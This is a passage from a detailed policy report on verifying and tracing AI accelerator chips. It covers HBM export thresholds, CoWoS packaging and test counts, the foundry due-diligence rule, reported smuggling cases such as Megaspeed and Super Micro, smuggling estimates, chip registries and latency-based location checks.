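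The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defined the controlled memory by its bandwidth density, the amount of data a stack can transfer per second divided by its area. The control begins above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of BIS's December 5, 2024, Chip Controls*. CSIS gives a threshold of 3.3, a number that also appears in BIS's *License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)* (2025), which allows some exports of controlled memory below 3.3 without an individual licence.

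HBM3 transfers 819 GB per second, according to Design & Reuse's *JEDEC Publishes HBM3 Update to High Bandwidth Memory (HBM) Standard*. Divided by Epoch AI's footprint of 121 mm², that is about 6.8 GB per second per mm², well above both thresholds. Early HBM2 stacks transferred 256 GB per second, which is 2.1 per mm² on the same footprint or 2.8 on a smaller one of 92 mm². Both densities are in the range where the exception is available, and officials told CSIS that they intended to allow HBM2 sales with strict checks. The classification of older stacks is less certain because their areas are not all public, as The Next Platform's *US Curbs HBM Exports To China* pointed out.

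The exception's conditions amount to a small tracing scheme. The company that designs the finished chip must buy the memory directly from the exporter, not through a distributor, and the exporter must ship it straight to the packaging site. Unless the packaging company is based in the United States or one of a group of allied countries, it must send the finished chips back to the exporter, which checks that they contain as many stacks as it sent. If the numbers differ by more than 1 percent, the exporter must resolve the discrepancy before it ships anything more to that customer or packaging site. If it can't, it must report the quantities to BIS within 60 days.

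Ordinary production losses could easily exceed that margin. Epoch AI puts the packaging yield of TSMC's established CoWoS process at 95 to 99 percent, so between 1 and 5 percent of stacks would normally end up in failed packages. An exporter who sent 100,000 stacks and got back 97,000 would need evidence that the other 3,000 were scrap, and the simplest evidence would be the failed packages.

Exporters in the United States must also mark shipments under the exception with a separate code, introduced in *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C71* (2024), a notice about customs filings. The code makes these shipments easy to find in American trade data, but that data would not include a shipment from South Korea to China.

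### Memory inside finished accelerators

The December 2024 control does not cover memory already packaged with a processor. BIS regulates those packages mainly by their computing performance. The distinction is practical because Huawei needs loose stacks to build its own accelerators and can't normally reuse the memory in an Nvidia accelerator.

The distinction allowed a lot of memory into China. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market with reduced computing performance but 96 GB of HBM. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 350,000 H20s in the first quarter of 2025, when the control on loose stacks already applied. Those accelerators contained about 34 million GB of memory, as much as 1.4 million loose 24 GB stacks. The exemption also created an incentive to attach memory to a simple processor so loosely that the buyer could remove it. AI Frontiers reports that several Taiwanese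 companies did this.

The export control on memory stacks sold separately was still in force in February 2026, according to AI Frontiers, although China had reportedly pressed Washington to relax it in 2025. The rules on chips that contain the memory have changed more. The United States began requiring licences for the H20 in April 2025, approved sales again in August, and later allowed sales of the H200, which contains newer memory than China can legally buy as separate stacks.

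In November 2025 BIS suspended for one year a rule that would have extended the Entity List, the trade blacklist that includes Huawei, to companies majority-owned by those on it. The suspension makes less difference to memory than to manufacturing equipment, because the HBM control already covers companies with Chinese parents, whether or not they are on the list.

### Could customised base dies identify the buyer?

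Memory makers have begun to offer base dies with circuits designed for a particular customer, mainly for HBM4E and later generations. A verifier could trace such a die to the company that ordered it in the same ways as an accelerator's logic die, by checking the die maker's records or having an expert open the package.

Customisation could also make a stack harder to resell, depending on what the customer changes. A stack whose base die uses a private connection to the processor will be of little use to anyone else, but another designer may still be able to use one that keeps the standard connection and adds a few functions.

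Even a unique base die would identify only the company that placed the order. Telling shipments apart would still require serial numbers, and the die would not expose a front company like Sophgo until someone found the stacks in the wrong place. A memory maker could also bond the same memory dies to standard base dies and leave those stacks out of its records. As long as standard stacks remain on sale, a buyer who wants to avoid being traced can choose them.

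## Advanced packaging and testing: where the parts are joined and counted

Logic dies and memory stacks usually come from different companies and are first joined at the packaging plant. The plant has to count both, because every package needs a fixed number of each. A verifier can therefore check the figures declared by the foundry and the memory maker against the plant's records. These records are most useful when the packager and the foundry are separate companies, but for Nvidia's accelerators both are often TSMC.

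### How CoWoS joins the parts

The packaging plant receives wafers of logic dies with their wafer maps, cuts up the wafers and sets the failed dies aside. The memory makers deliver finished stacks. A designer such as Nvidia typically buys the memory directly, so the packager holds another company's property, and the customer will want an explanation for any of these costly stacks that go missing.

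Machines then place the dies and stacks on an interposer wafer, which has room for several packages. They solder the tiny contacts together, fill the gaps with resin and cover the parts with a moulding compound. This is the "chip on wafer" half of CoWoS. In the version TSMC uses for Blackwell, the interposer is a moulded layer with small silicon bridges set into it.

The placement machines can log which die went into which position. Such a log, combined with the identifiers in the dies and stacks, would link every finished package to a position on a logic wafer and to eight specific memory stacks. TSMC has not published how complete its logs are.

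In the "on substrate" half, the plant grinds down the back of the interposer wafer, cuts the wafer into separate units and mounts each unit on a substrate. It adds a lid and the solder balls that will connect the package to a circuit board. The finished package then goes to final test.

The number of packages on a wafer depends mainly on the size of the interposer. Nvidia's B300 has two logic dies of roughly 800 mm² each and eight memory stacks of about 121 mm². Together they cover about 2,570 mm², and gaps and margins might bring the total to 2,800 mm². A square of that area is 53 mm wide, and 17 such squares fit on a 300 mm wafer. The real interposer is unlikely to be exactly square, so 16 is a reasonable working figure. (The formula for logic dies gives only 12 or 13, because it becomes inaccurate for such large pieces.)

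The table shows the numbers that should agree for one wafer of B300s, before any losses.

| Item | Per package | Per wafer of 16 packages | Who else has a record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic dies | 2 | 32 | The foundry |
| Memory stacks | 8 | 128 | SK hynix, Samsung or Micron |
| Substrates | 1 | 16 | Substrate makers such as Ibiden and Unimicron |
| Finished packages | 1 | 16 | The test house and Nvidia |

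At the end of 2025, TSMC could process an estimated 65,000 to 75,000 CoWoS wafers a month. If it had used all of that capacity for packages the size of the B300, it could have made between 1.0 and 1.2 million of them a month. That maximum has probably risen since, and the lines also handle products of other sizes. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon took nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS output in late 2024 and early 2025, and that their share later fell to 80–85 percent as TSMC expanded. A verifier would need to know what the other customers were making.

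A capacity ceiling is most informative when the plant's lines are full. If the declared packages account for every wafer the plant can process, it has no capacity left for undeclared ones. If a fifth of its capacity is idle, the same plant could make more than 200,000 extra B300s a month. *IC design firms race to secure packaging capacity* (Liu, 2026) reports that packaging and testing were still the most pressing bottleneck for chip designers in June 2026. But that shortage extended beyond accelerators, so it doesn't show that every CoWoS line was full.

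### What the packager can confirm

Suppose a foundry reports sending 200,000 logic dies to an outside packager, which has receipts for 210,000. One of the two records is wrong, and the verifier knows which shipments to examine. The same comparison works for memory. A memory maker that left 18,000 good stacks out of its records would have to send them somewhere, and if they went to an ordinary packaging plant, they would appear in the plant's delivery records.

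To hide 1,000 finished B300s, a packager would have to explain what happened to the 8,000 memory stacks and 1,000 substrates that other companies had recorded as delivered.

A packager knows only about the parts that reach its plant. A count at TSMC's packaging lines would have missed the dies TSMC made for Sophgo, because they left the company unpackaged. For every shipment of unpackaged dies, the verifier would have to find out which plant received them and obtain that plant's records too.

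When TSMC both makes and packages a die, one of these comparisons is no longer independent, because TSMC could enter the same false number at both stages. Using two sites with different staff and software would make this harder to keep secret, but both would still answer to the same management. Independent evidence would have to come from the memory and substrate makers, the designer and any outside test house.

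### Other packaging companies

TSMC has outsourced some of the "on substrate" packaging work to the Taiwanese group ASE, which owns SPIL, and to Amkor. When half-finished units move between companies, both the sender and the recipient have reason to count them, since each would otherwise risk paying for the other's losses. Outsourcing therefore creates an independent record in the middle of a process that TSMC would otherwise document alone.

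Packaging is also spreading to more locations. In October 2024, TSMC and Amkor agreed that Amkor would offer packaging, including CoWoS, at a planned plant in Arizona, near TSMC's American foundry. A verifier would have to inspect each new plant or miss the units packaged there, and comparing records would take more work as half-finished units crossed borders.

Intel offers an alternative to CoWoS called EMIB, which embeds small silicon bridges in the substrate and needs no large interposer. Its capacity can't be compared directly with CoWoS wafer counts, and a verifier who counted only interposer wafers would miss accelerators made this way. Counts of logic dies, memory stacks and substrates would still include them.

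Samsung's version, I-Cube, is closer to CoWoS because it places logic and memory side by side on an interposer. If Samsung made an entire accelerator, it would hold the records for the dies, stacks and packages, and its affiliate Samsung Electro-Mechanics could supply the substrate. The designer might be the only independent company with a count. Adding Samsung would make the supply chain less dependent on TSMC but could make these accelerators harder to verify.

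### Final test

KYEC, based in Taiwan, tests some of Nvidia's packages. In final test, a machine presses the package into a socket, supplies power and runs programs that check the logic, the memory and the connections between them. Manufacturers may also run packages hot for hours to make weak ones fail early. The tester logs each package's result and assigns the package to a category, much as it does for dies on a wafer.

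KYEC's receipts would show how many packages the packager sent, and its test logs would show how many worked. If TSMC declared 48,000 packages and KYEC received 50,000, the two records would conflict even if both companies reported the same yield. The test logs can also link a package's serial number to the identifiers of its dies.

A verifier could also estimate, more roughly, how many packages a test house handled from its invoices, because test houses commonly charge for machine time. If each package occupied a socket for 30 minutes, one socket could test at most 48 packages a day, and 500 sockets could test at most 720,000 in a 30-day month. The 30 minutes is only an illustration, and test time can change because designers change their test programs as a product matures.

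KYEC is separate from TSMC, but its independence is limited because Nvidia is a customer of both and could try to influence both. Someone making undeclared accelerators could also use a different test house or skip some of the tests. Skipping tests would save time but lead to more failures in the data centre, which a government that badly wanted the chips might accept.

### Units that can drop out of the count

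A packager could understate its yield just as a foundry could. At 70,000 wafers a month and 16 packages per wafer, one percentage point of yield is about 11,000 packages a month. Rejected packages are easier to check than bad dies, because each is several centimetres wide and contains expensive memory. A verifier could ask the plant to keep them until someone had counted them and tested a sample. Without that check, a certificate from a scrap company would not establish what had been destroyed.

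Some rejects are still usable, as partly defective dies are, because a designer can sell a package with less active memory. Counting parts correctly also takes care. Nvidia's H100 has six positions for memory, but only five contain working stacks, so someone counting positions in a photograph would overestimate the memory by a fifth.

Retesting can also distort the count. A good package can fail because of dirt in the socket and pass an hour later. A plant that counts tests will count that package twice. If the plant removes the package from the main lot and returns it under a new lot number, the package may be recorded as both scrap and output. Counting unique serial numbers avoids most of these errors, provided the plant assigns each number before the first test and keeps it through any repair.

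Engineering samples are a smaller gap. Before mass production, designers order early packages, which they use to test the design, write software and demonstrate the product to customers. Many of these samples work as accelerators, but they may never appear in sales figures, and the plant may record them under a development project. A declaration should include them from the beginning, because a company could otherwise label an ordinary production run as samples.

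### The foundry due-diligence rule

The United States gave packagers' statements legal weight in January 2025 with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), usually called the foundry due-diligence rule. The rule followed the discovery of TSMC dies in Huawei accelerators. Companies had to comply from 31 January.

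Previous guidance had told foundries to be suspicious of a chip with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. BIS concluded that some chips with fewer transistors could still exceed its performance limits. It also described how a customer could get around the guidance by ordering a die with just under 50 billion transistors and then paying another company to build it into a more powerful package, which the foundry might never see.

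The rule therefore requires a foundry or packager exporting a logic chip made with a 16/14-nanometre or more advanced process to presume that it is a restricted data-centre chip. The exporter can overcome this presumption if BIS has approved the chip's designer. The first list had 33 approved designers, including Nvidia, AMD and Google's parent company. Designers could also qualify as "authorized" if they were headquartered in Taiwan or certain allied countries, had no parent in China, and gave the foundry information to pass on to BIS.

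For other designers, the rule relied on whoever packaged the chip to attest to what the package contained. This could be the foundry, if it did the packaging itself outside China and other countries under American arms restrictions, or an outside packager on BIS's approved list. The original list had 24 companies, including TSMC, ASE, Amkor, Intel and Samsung, but not KYEC. BIS excluded companies with headquarters or parent companies in China because they might be pressured to give foundries false information.

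The attestation had to state that the finished package contained fewer than 30 billion transistors. For packages without high-bandwidth memory, the limit would rise to 35 billion for exports completed in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. BIS calculates the number of transistors by multiplying the area of each die by the greatest transistor density that the manufacturing process allows.

BIS's method overestimates the number of transistors in many designs. Nvidia's A100, made with TSMC's 7-nanometre process, has about 66 million transistors per square millimetre. At that density, a 666 mm² die, the size of the Ascend 910B's, would have 44 billion transistors, below the threshold in the old guidance. BIS's method instead uses the roughly 90 million per square millimetre that the process allows, which gives 60 billion, twice the new limit.

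If companies had followed this rule in 2023 and 2024, TSMC would have had trouble shipping loose dies to Sophgo without a licence. Sophgo could not have qualified as an approved or authorized designer, so for an unlicensed shipment to go ahead, an approved packager would have had to handle the dies and make a false attestation. *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, a CSIS paper co-written by a former TSMC lawyer, says that no Chinese packager had approved status. TSMC reportedly went further than the rule and stopped shipping orders for packaging at Chinese plants, even when an approved company owned them. Wang and Li reported in *Taiwan OSAT firms set to benefit from TSMC's enforcement of BIS whitelist* that TSMC also told Chinese designers to use approved packagers.

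The attestation is little help in counting accelerators because it describes the type of chip but not how many the packager made. Foundries report quantities separately, in quarterly reports to BIS that list product names and the number sold for authorized designers. They don't have to report on approved designers, so the reports would not include Nvidia's accelerators. The reporting system could cover them, but BIS designed it to watch less familiar customers. CSIS also doubted that BIS had the capacity to enforce the rule.

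### The dispute over enforcement in 2026

The foundry rule determined which chips foundries should treat as restricted, but it depended on another regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule, to require licences for sending those chips to most of the world. In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce that regulation. Companies then disagreed about whether the foundry rule still affected shipments to designers outside China.

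In a July 2026 letter for the Senate Banking Committee, Elizabeth Warren argued that it had lost its force, and that foundries could again make advanced chips for unvetted intermediaries in third countries. She asked BIS for all the quarterly reports foundries had submitted since the announcement. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, was more cautious, writing in August that the announcement had created ambiguity about unpackaged dies but that many companies already treated the licence requirement as binding (*Moolenaar*, 2026).

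The government's actions were inconsistent. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) was still amending the foundry rule in April, when it gave designers until 31 December to apply for approved status. In May the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, decided that the non-enforcement announcement was a rule. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) concluded that the AI Diffusion Rule remained legally in effect.

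BIS guidance issued on 31 May confirmed that companies with Chinese parents needed licences wherever they were located, a requirement that National Law Review's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* (2026) traces to 2023. But Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, pointed out that the guidance did not make foundries check whether a customer was acting as an intermediary for a Chinese company, according to TrendForce's *U.S. Moves to Block AI Chip Exports to Overseas Chinese Units* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China* (2026) noted that any such intermediary would face a practical obstacle because TSMC had reportedly sold out its most advanced processes through 2028.

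A new rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 settled the main legal question by formally withdrawing the AI Diffusion Rule and creating a separate worldwide licence requirement for restricted chips whose designers are neither approved nor authorized. Moolenaar had suggested this solution in his letter. Only designers based in Taiwan or the listed allied countries can qualify as authorized, and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that this excludes Israeli companies unless BIS has already approved them.

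Under the new rule, an attestation from a foundry or approved packager is also no longer enough if the designer is based in, or has its ultimate parent in, China, certain other restricted countries, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), such a designer must generally be approved or authorized itself. 이 (2026) explained in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* that BIS wanted to stop Chinese companies from obtaining chips through shell companies in third countries. The report also described concern that Samsung's foundry and Korean packagers would lose business.

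The change is understandable, because a packager can measure a die but may not know who owns the company that ordered it. The change also means that honest designers in those countries can no longer clear a small phone or car chip just by having a trusted company package it. TSMC held several shipments while it checked its customers against the new rule, according to a Nikkei Asia report relayed by Morales. TSMC had not confirmed this when The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026) appeared.

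## Server assembly, shipment and sale

After final test, an accelerator leaves the small group of companies that make chips and enters the ordinary trade in computer equipment. Companies still issue serial numbers, invoices and customs papers for it, but fewer of them have a reason to care whether these records are right. A foundry and a packager check each other's counts because mistakes cost them money. But when a distributor sells a server to a front company, the quantity and price on the invoice may be correct, and neither side loses anything if the server then goes to a forbidden buyer.

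### From a board to an owner

A contract manufacturer such as Hon Hai gives a new serial number to each board, server and rack it builds. A Blackwell rack with 72 accelerators may have a single number on its label, but the rack contains 144 logic dies and 576 memory stacks. To trace a rack's label to its dies, a verifier would need the rack maker's build record, a record linking each package to its dies, and the foundry's list of chip identifiers. Different companies hold these records, and no single company needs the whole set for its own business.

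An invoice names the seller, the buyer, the product and the price. It may list the servers' serial numbers, but the seller has little reason to list the chips inside them. A customs declaration adds the sender, the recipient, the country of destination and a tariff code, but the codes used for AI servers also cover ordinary servers and computer parts. If the exporting and importing countries both cooperate, a verifier can compare their declarations for the same shipment.

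Warranty records can help locate some servers after they are sold. When an owner asks for a repair, the manufacturer learns where the server with that serial number is. Someone with smuggled servers would probably avoid making a claim or have a dealer make it, so these records are most complete for honest customers.

| Hand-over | What the companies write down | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
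| Packaged accelerator to server maker | Package, board and server serial numbers; build and test records | The chip designer and the test house |
| Server maker to distributor or cloud company | Invoice, packing list, start of warranty | Tax authorities and auditors, who can compare both companies' copies |
| Shipment across a border | Sender, recipient, destination, tariff code, quantity and value | Customs authorities in both countries |
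| Installation in a data centre | The owner's inventory; warranty claims; data from monitoring software | The manufacturer, or an inspector on site |
| Later resale | Whatever the two parties choose to keep | Often nobody outside the sale |

### False descriptions and indirect routes

The owner of Hao Global, a company in the Houston area, pleaded guilty in 2025 to smuggling after buying Nvidia H100s and H200s from a supplier in North Carolina. According to KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025), prosecutors said shipping papers described the goods with phrases such as "adapter modules". They also said Hao Global had virtually no assets and received more than $50 million from companies and people with ties to China. The supplier could have kept perfect sales records without knowing any of this. The buyer's finances would have given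 a verifier better evidence than the customs forms.

Other shippers declare the chips openly and assume that nobody will compare the records. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, searched trade data from Southeast Asia and identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia processors, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and January 2026, usually as one item in a much larger contract. The study counts only chips that the documents mention explicitly, so it would miss a shipment labelled "adapter modules".

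### Megaspeed's imports and its data centres

Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, is a rare case in which a buyer's imports can be compared with the equipment at its sites. Bloomberg found that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors from its founding in 2023 to November 2025, according to a passage quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Nvidia had catalogued servers and racks at Megaspeed's sites equivalent to about 86,000 processors. The difference is about 50,000 processors, which Epoch AI values at roughly $1.7 billion.

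Such a gap does not prove smuggling. Some of the servers may have been in storage or in transit to a data centre, and the imports and the catalogue may not cover exactly the same dates. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of the missing processors reached China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. According to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Says Alice Huang Left in 2025, Opens Probe* (2026), it has hired outside lawyers to investigate the press reports, whose assertions it calls "not supported by verifiable evidence". To explain the gap, the company would have to produce either its warehouse and resale records or the processors themselves.

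American officials began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. According to a government statement described in Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’*, they asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June. Officials also carried out an on-site check with Singaporean law enforcement. Yet Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* that Bloomberg had found a further $787 million of imports after Nvidia said it had cut the company off.

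The New York Times reported that a Malaysian subsidiary continued to receive large shipments for eight months after the listing. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*, Nvidia says the Commerce Department had given it permission. If so, the shipments may have been legal, but the "no sell" list was still a poor guide to where the chips went. Ownership is also unclear, which matters because American licence requirements depend partly on where a buyer's parent company is. C4ADS describes a complex network of ultimate owners who may have ties to China.

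A government with the legal power to demand records may not use it freely. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia intervened in US probe of Megaspeed chip smuggling* cites unnamed people familiar with the inquiry, who said that BIS staff had to send requests to Nvidia through a senior official or get his approval, and that the Justice Department asked BIS in late 2025 to pause its work on the case. A BIS spokesperson said that the agency conducts all enforcement "strictly by the book". By November 2026 the Justice and Commerce departments had confirmed a criminal investigation, but the allegations remained unproven.

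### The Super Micro case

In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to divert American-made servers to China, according to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. They were Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a sales manager in Taiwan; and Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor. The indictment alleges that the group sent servers to a Southeast Asian company that ordered about $2.5 billion worth, and that brokers then moved most of them to China. It gives a specific figure for only some of the servers moved to China, about $510 million worth in April and May 2025.

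Singh, Freifeld and Nellis reported for Reuters on prosecutors' allegation that the group staged thousands of non-working replicas for inspection after the real servers had gone to China. Workers allegedly used hair dryers to loosen the labels on the real servers, then put those labels on the replicas. The indictment also accuses Sun of helping to stage replicas in December 2025 and lying to a Commerce Department officer who came to inspect them, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*.

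Sun pleaded guilty to four counts on 8 October 2026. Liaw has pleaded not guilty. His trial was set for 2 November, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*. Chang has not appeared in court. Super Micro is not a defendant and said in August that its current senior leaders had not known of the scheme, according to *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026).

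If the allegations are true, an inspector who compared the labels with a packing list would have found that they matched. Switching on a random sample of servers and reading the numbers stored in their chips would have exposed the replicas, because they had no working chips to read. This check takes longer, especially when the servers are boxed in a warehouse, and an inspector might manage only a few dozen in a day. But if most of the stock were fake, checking a few servers would be enough to reveal the fraud.

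### Estimates of smuggling to China

In April 2026, Epoch AI published the most detailed estimate of how much AI computing power had been smuggled into China. Its median through the end of 2025 was 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent confidence range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China. The estimate counts only chips that physically entered the country and excludes those that Chinese companies rent abroad.

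Epoch AI estimated the number of chips smuggled into China in two ways, once from diversions out of legitimate trade and once from chips reaching buyers there. The diversion estimate started with alleged cases from indictments and press investigations, which add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents because many of the chips are more powerful than an H100. Epoch AI then lowered the total to account for allegations that might be false or exaggerated, and raised it to account for undiscovered smuggling.

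The second adjustment, for undiscovered smuggling, matters most. Suppose that 150,000 H100-equivalents from the known cases reached China. The true total would be 600,000 if investigators had discovered a quarter of all smuggling, 1.5 million if they had discovered 10 percent, and about 190,000 if they had discovered 80 percent. Epoch AI uses a median detection rate of about 25 percent, chosen partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. Its full model gives a median of 530,000 for this side of the estimate, with a range from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

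For the resale side, Epoch AI multiplied the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each might sell in a year, then added an allowance for buyers who import chips without a dealer. For 2024, it assumed there were between 38 and 150 dealers, most of them selling between 204 and 12,000 chips. This gave a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents through the end of 2025, with an even wider range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

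Epoch AI then averaged the two estimates, giving more weight to the one based on diversion. The average has a narrower range than either estimate alone, which is justified only if the two tend to be wrong for different reasons. Several dealers appear in both estimates, and some of the same chips may too. The diversion estimate also depends heavily on two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, which account for about nine-tenths of the H100-equivalents on its list. If Megaspeed's missing processors have an innocent explanation, the list's total would fall by almost 40 percent.

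An earlier estimate by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, covered only 2024. Its report *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) gave a median of about 140,000 chips and a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI's median for the same year is 169,000 chips. Epoch AI based its resale calculation on CNAS's model, so the agreement between the two estimates is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

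CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The advertised quantities implied a total stock of around 100,000 H100s, though CNAS called this data patchy and probably unreliable. Dealers can advertise chips they don't have, and several dealers can advertise the same chips.

The C4ADS study documents roughly 500 chips, less than a thousandth of Epoch AI's median. This figure assumes that the 50 shipments contained about 450 chips, based on the roughly $30,000 per chip that the universities paid. The study is good evidence of the routes that smugglers use but poor evidence of how many chips they move, because few smugglers would describe their goods accurately in public records.

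The upper end of Epoch AI's range for smuggled accelerators is more than five times the lower end, and nobody can count the accelerators to narrow it. For some of the largest suspected losses, the evidence is a newspaper's comparison of imports with an incomplete inventory. By contrast, a packaging plant and its suppliers might disagree by a few percent about how many units they handled, and they could recount them.

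### How many accelerators have a known owner

Public data can link most accelerators to an owner, at least in aggregate. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites Epoch AI figures that attribute 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, or 78 percent, to particular companies. Of the remaining 4.5 million, 1.12 million are in a general category for China, and 3.36 million belong to a mixture of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Factories have made more chips since then, so the shares are more useful than the totals.

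Estimating how many chips a company owns is much easier than finding them. The company's financial reports and a supplier's sales may support the estimate without identifying any serial number or building. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres covered sites with only about 15 percent of the 20.2 million chips, though Epoch AI looked only for facilities big enough to confirm from public sources. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites can reliably detect data centres above 10 megawatts, which is enough power for about 10,000 H100-equivalents. The amount of smuggled computing power, at Epoch AI's median estimate, would fit in 70 buildings below that size.

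The chips without a known owner may have been smuggled, or they may belong to a buyer too small for anyone to have counted, such as a university with 200 accelerators. A verifier cannot distinguish between these cases using public data.

### Chip registries

A registry would record each accelerator's serial number, owner and location, and owners would have to report every sale or move. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements, and seven include a registry. CNAS proposed a version for export controls, in which companies would notify BIS whenever they exported or re-exported a controlled chip or transferred its ownership.

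The manufacturer would make the first entry in the registry, ideally from the list of packages that passed final test. If a cloud company in Malaysia bought 1,000 accelerators, the seller and buyer would both report the transfer, and the registry would reject a transfer reported by only one of them. If police later found one of those accelerators in China, the last entry would identify the company that had to explain how it got there. Today an investigator may have to reconstruct the same history from invoices in several countries.

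A front company can still register its chips and ship them elsewhere the next day, which would make its entry as misleading as Sophgo's order at TSMC. The registry would therefore need inspections, and inspectors would have to choose for themselves which serial numbers to check. The registry would also miss undeclared production and any chips sold before it opened that their owners had not yet declared.

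Koopmanschap and Barten expect that tracking new chips from factory to data centre will be technically sufficient, because so few companies make them. They do not consider commercial and legal obstacles. These are substantial because a registry would give governments a list of every company's computing capacity, which many companies treat as a trade secret.

### Checking location from a chip's reply

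An accelerator could also help to confirm its own location. Transformer's 2025 article *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the main method. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends a message to the chip, which replies with a cryptographic proof of its identity, and the server times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 km in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within 4 milliseconds must be no more than 600 km away.

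Kuala Lumpur is more than 1,500 km from the nearest part of China, so a reply that fast to a server there would rule China out. Cheating can only make a reply slower. Network congestion also slows replies from honest operators, so the landmark servers have to be near the data centres. The article cites estimates of 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total.

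This method is better at identifying a chip's country than its building. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, puts its accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). The method also relies on the key inside the chip staying secret. Anyone who extracted the key could answer from a computer in Malaysia while the chip ran in China.

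*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) notes that the method reveals little during shipping and storage, when much of the alleged diversion takes place, because a boxed chip cannot reply. The report suggests using the method as a first check and following up suspicious results with video or a visit. Video is cheaper than a visit, but the owner could stage or fake it. Independent auditors could do some of this work for BIS, but no system for accrediting them existed when the report appeared.

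Nvidia's existing Fleet Intelligence software could support such checks. It runs on a customer's servers and sends data to a cloud service that Nvidia operates. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), the software works with the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, as well as Blackwell and Vera Rubin, but provides cryptographic proof of identity only for the newer two.

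On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing power) outside the United States to use the tool. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reported that it covered more than 100,000 processors, about 0.5% of the 20.2 million chips in the ownership figures, and that Nvidia also planned physical checks after delivery. Nvidia has not announced a start date or penalties, and a smuggler is unlikely to install the software voluntarily. The requirement will be most useful if Nvidia treats a missing reply as a reason to stop further deliveries.

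A chip's location does not show who is using it. Chinese companies have been able to rent accelerators legally in Malaysia and Singapore. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimates that smuggled and remotely used chips together make up almost half of China's AI computing power. American rules that took effect in November 2026 began to restrict such rentals. To enforce them, a verifier would need the cloud company's customer records, even if every chip were in its registered location.

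### American law in December 2026

The Chip Security Act would require some form of tracking for advanced AI chips sent abroad, but it was not yet law in early December 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March. According to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee agreed on 3 December to attach it to the annual defence bill, which was the last approval it needed from congressional leaders. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

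The committee's March text of the Act, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), would let the Commerce Department accept "periodic on-site audits or inventories" instead of location checks by signal. Rehman objects that owners could prepare for periodic audits, and argues that inspectors should arrive at random or with very little notice. The staged servers described in the Super Micro indictment support that objection. The March text gave the department up to a year to impose the requirement, compared with 180 days in the original bill.

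Chip companies have questioned whether tracking is feasible. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could implement the mandates, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not confirm his account, but its announcement about Fleet Intelligence later that month weakens the claim that tracking is infeasible.

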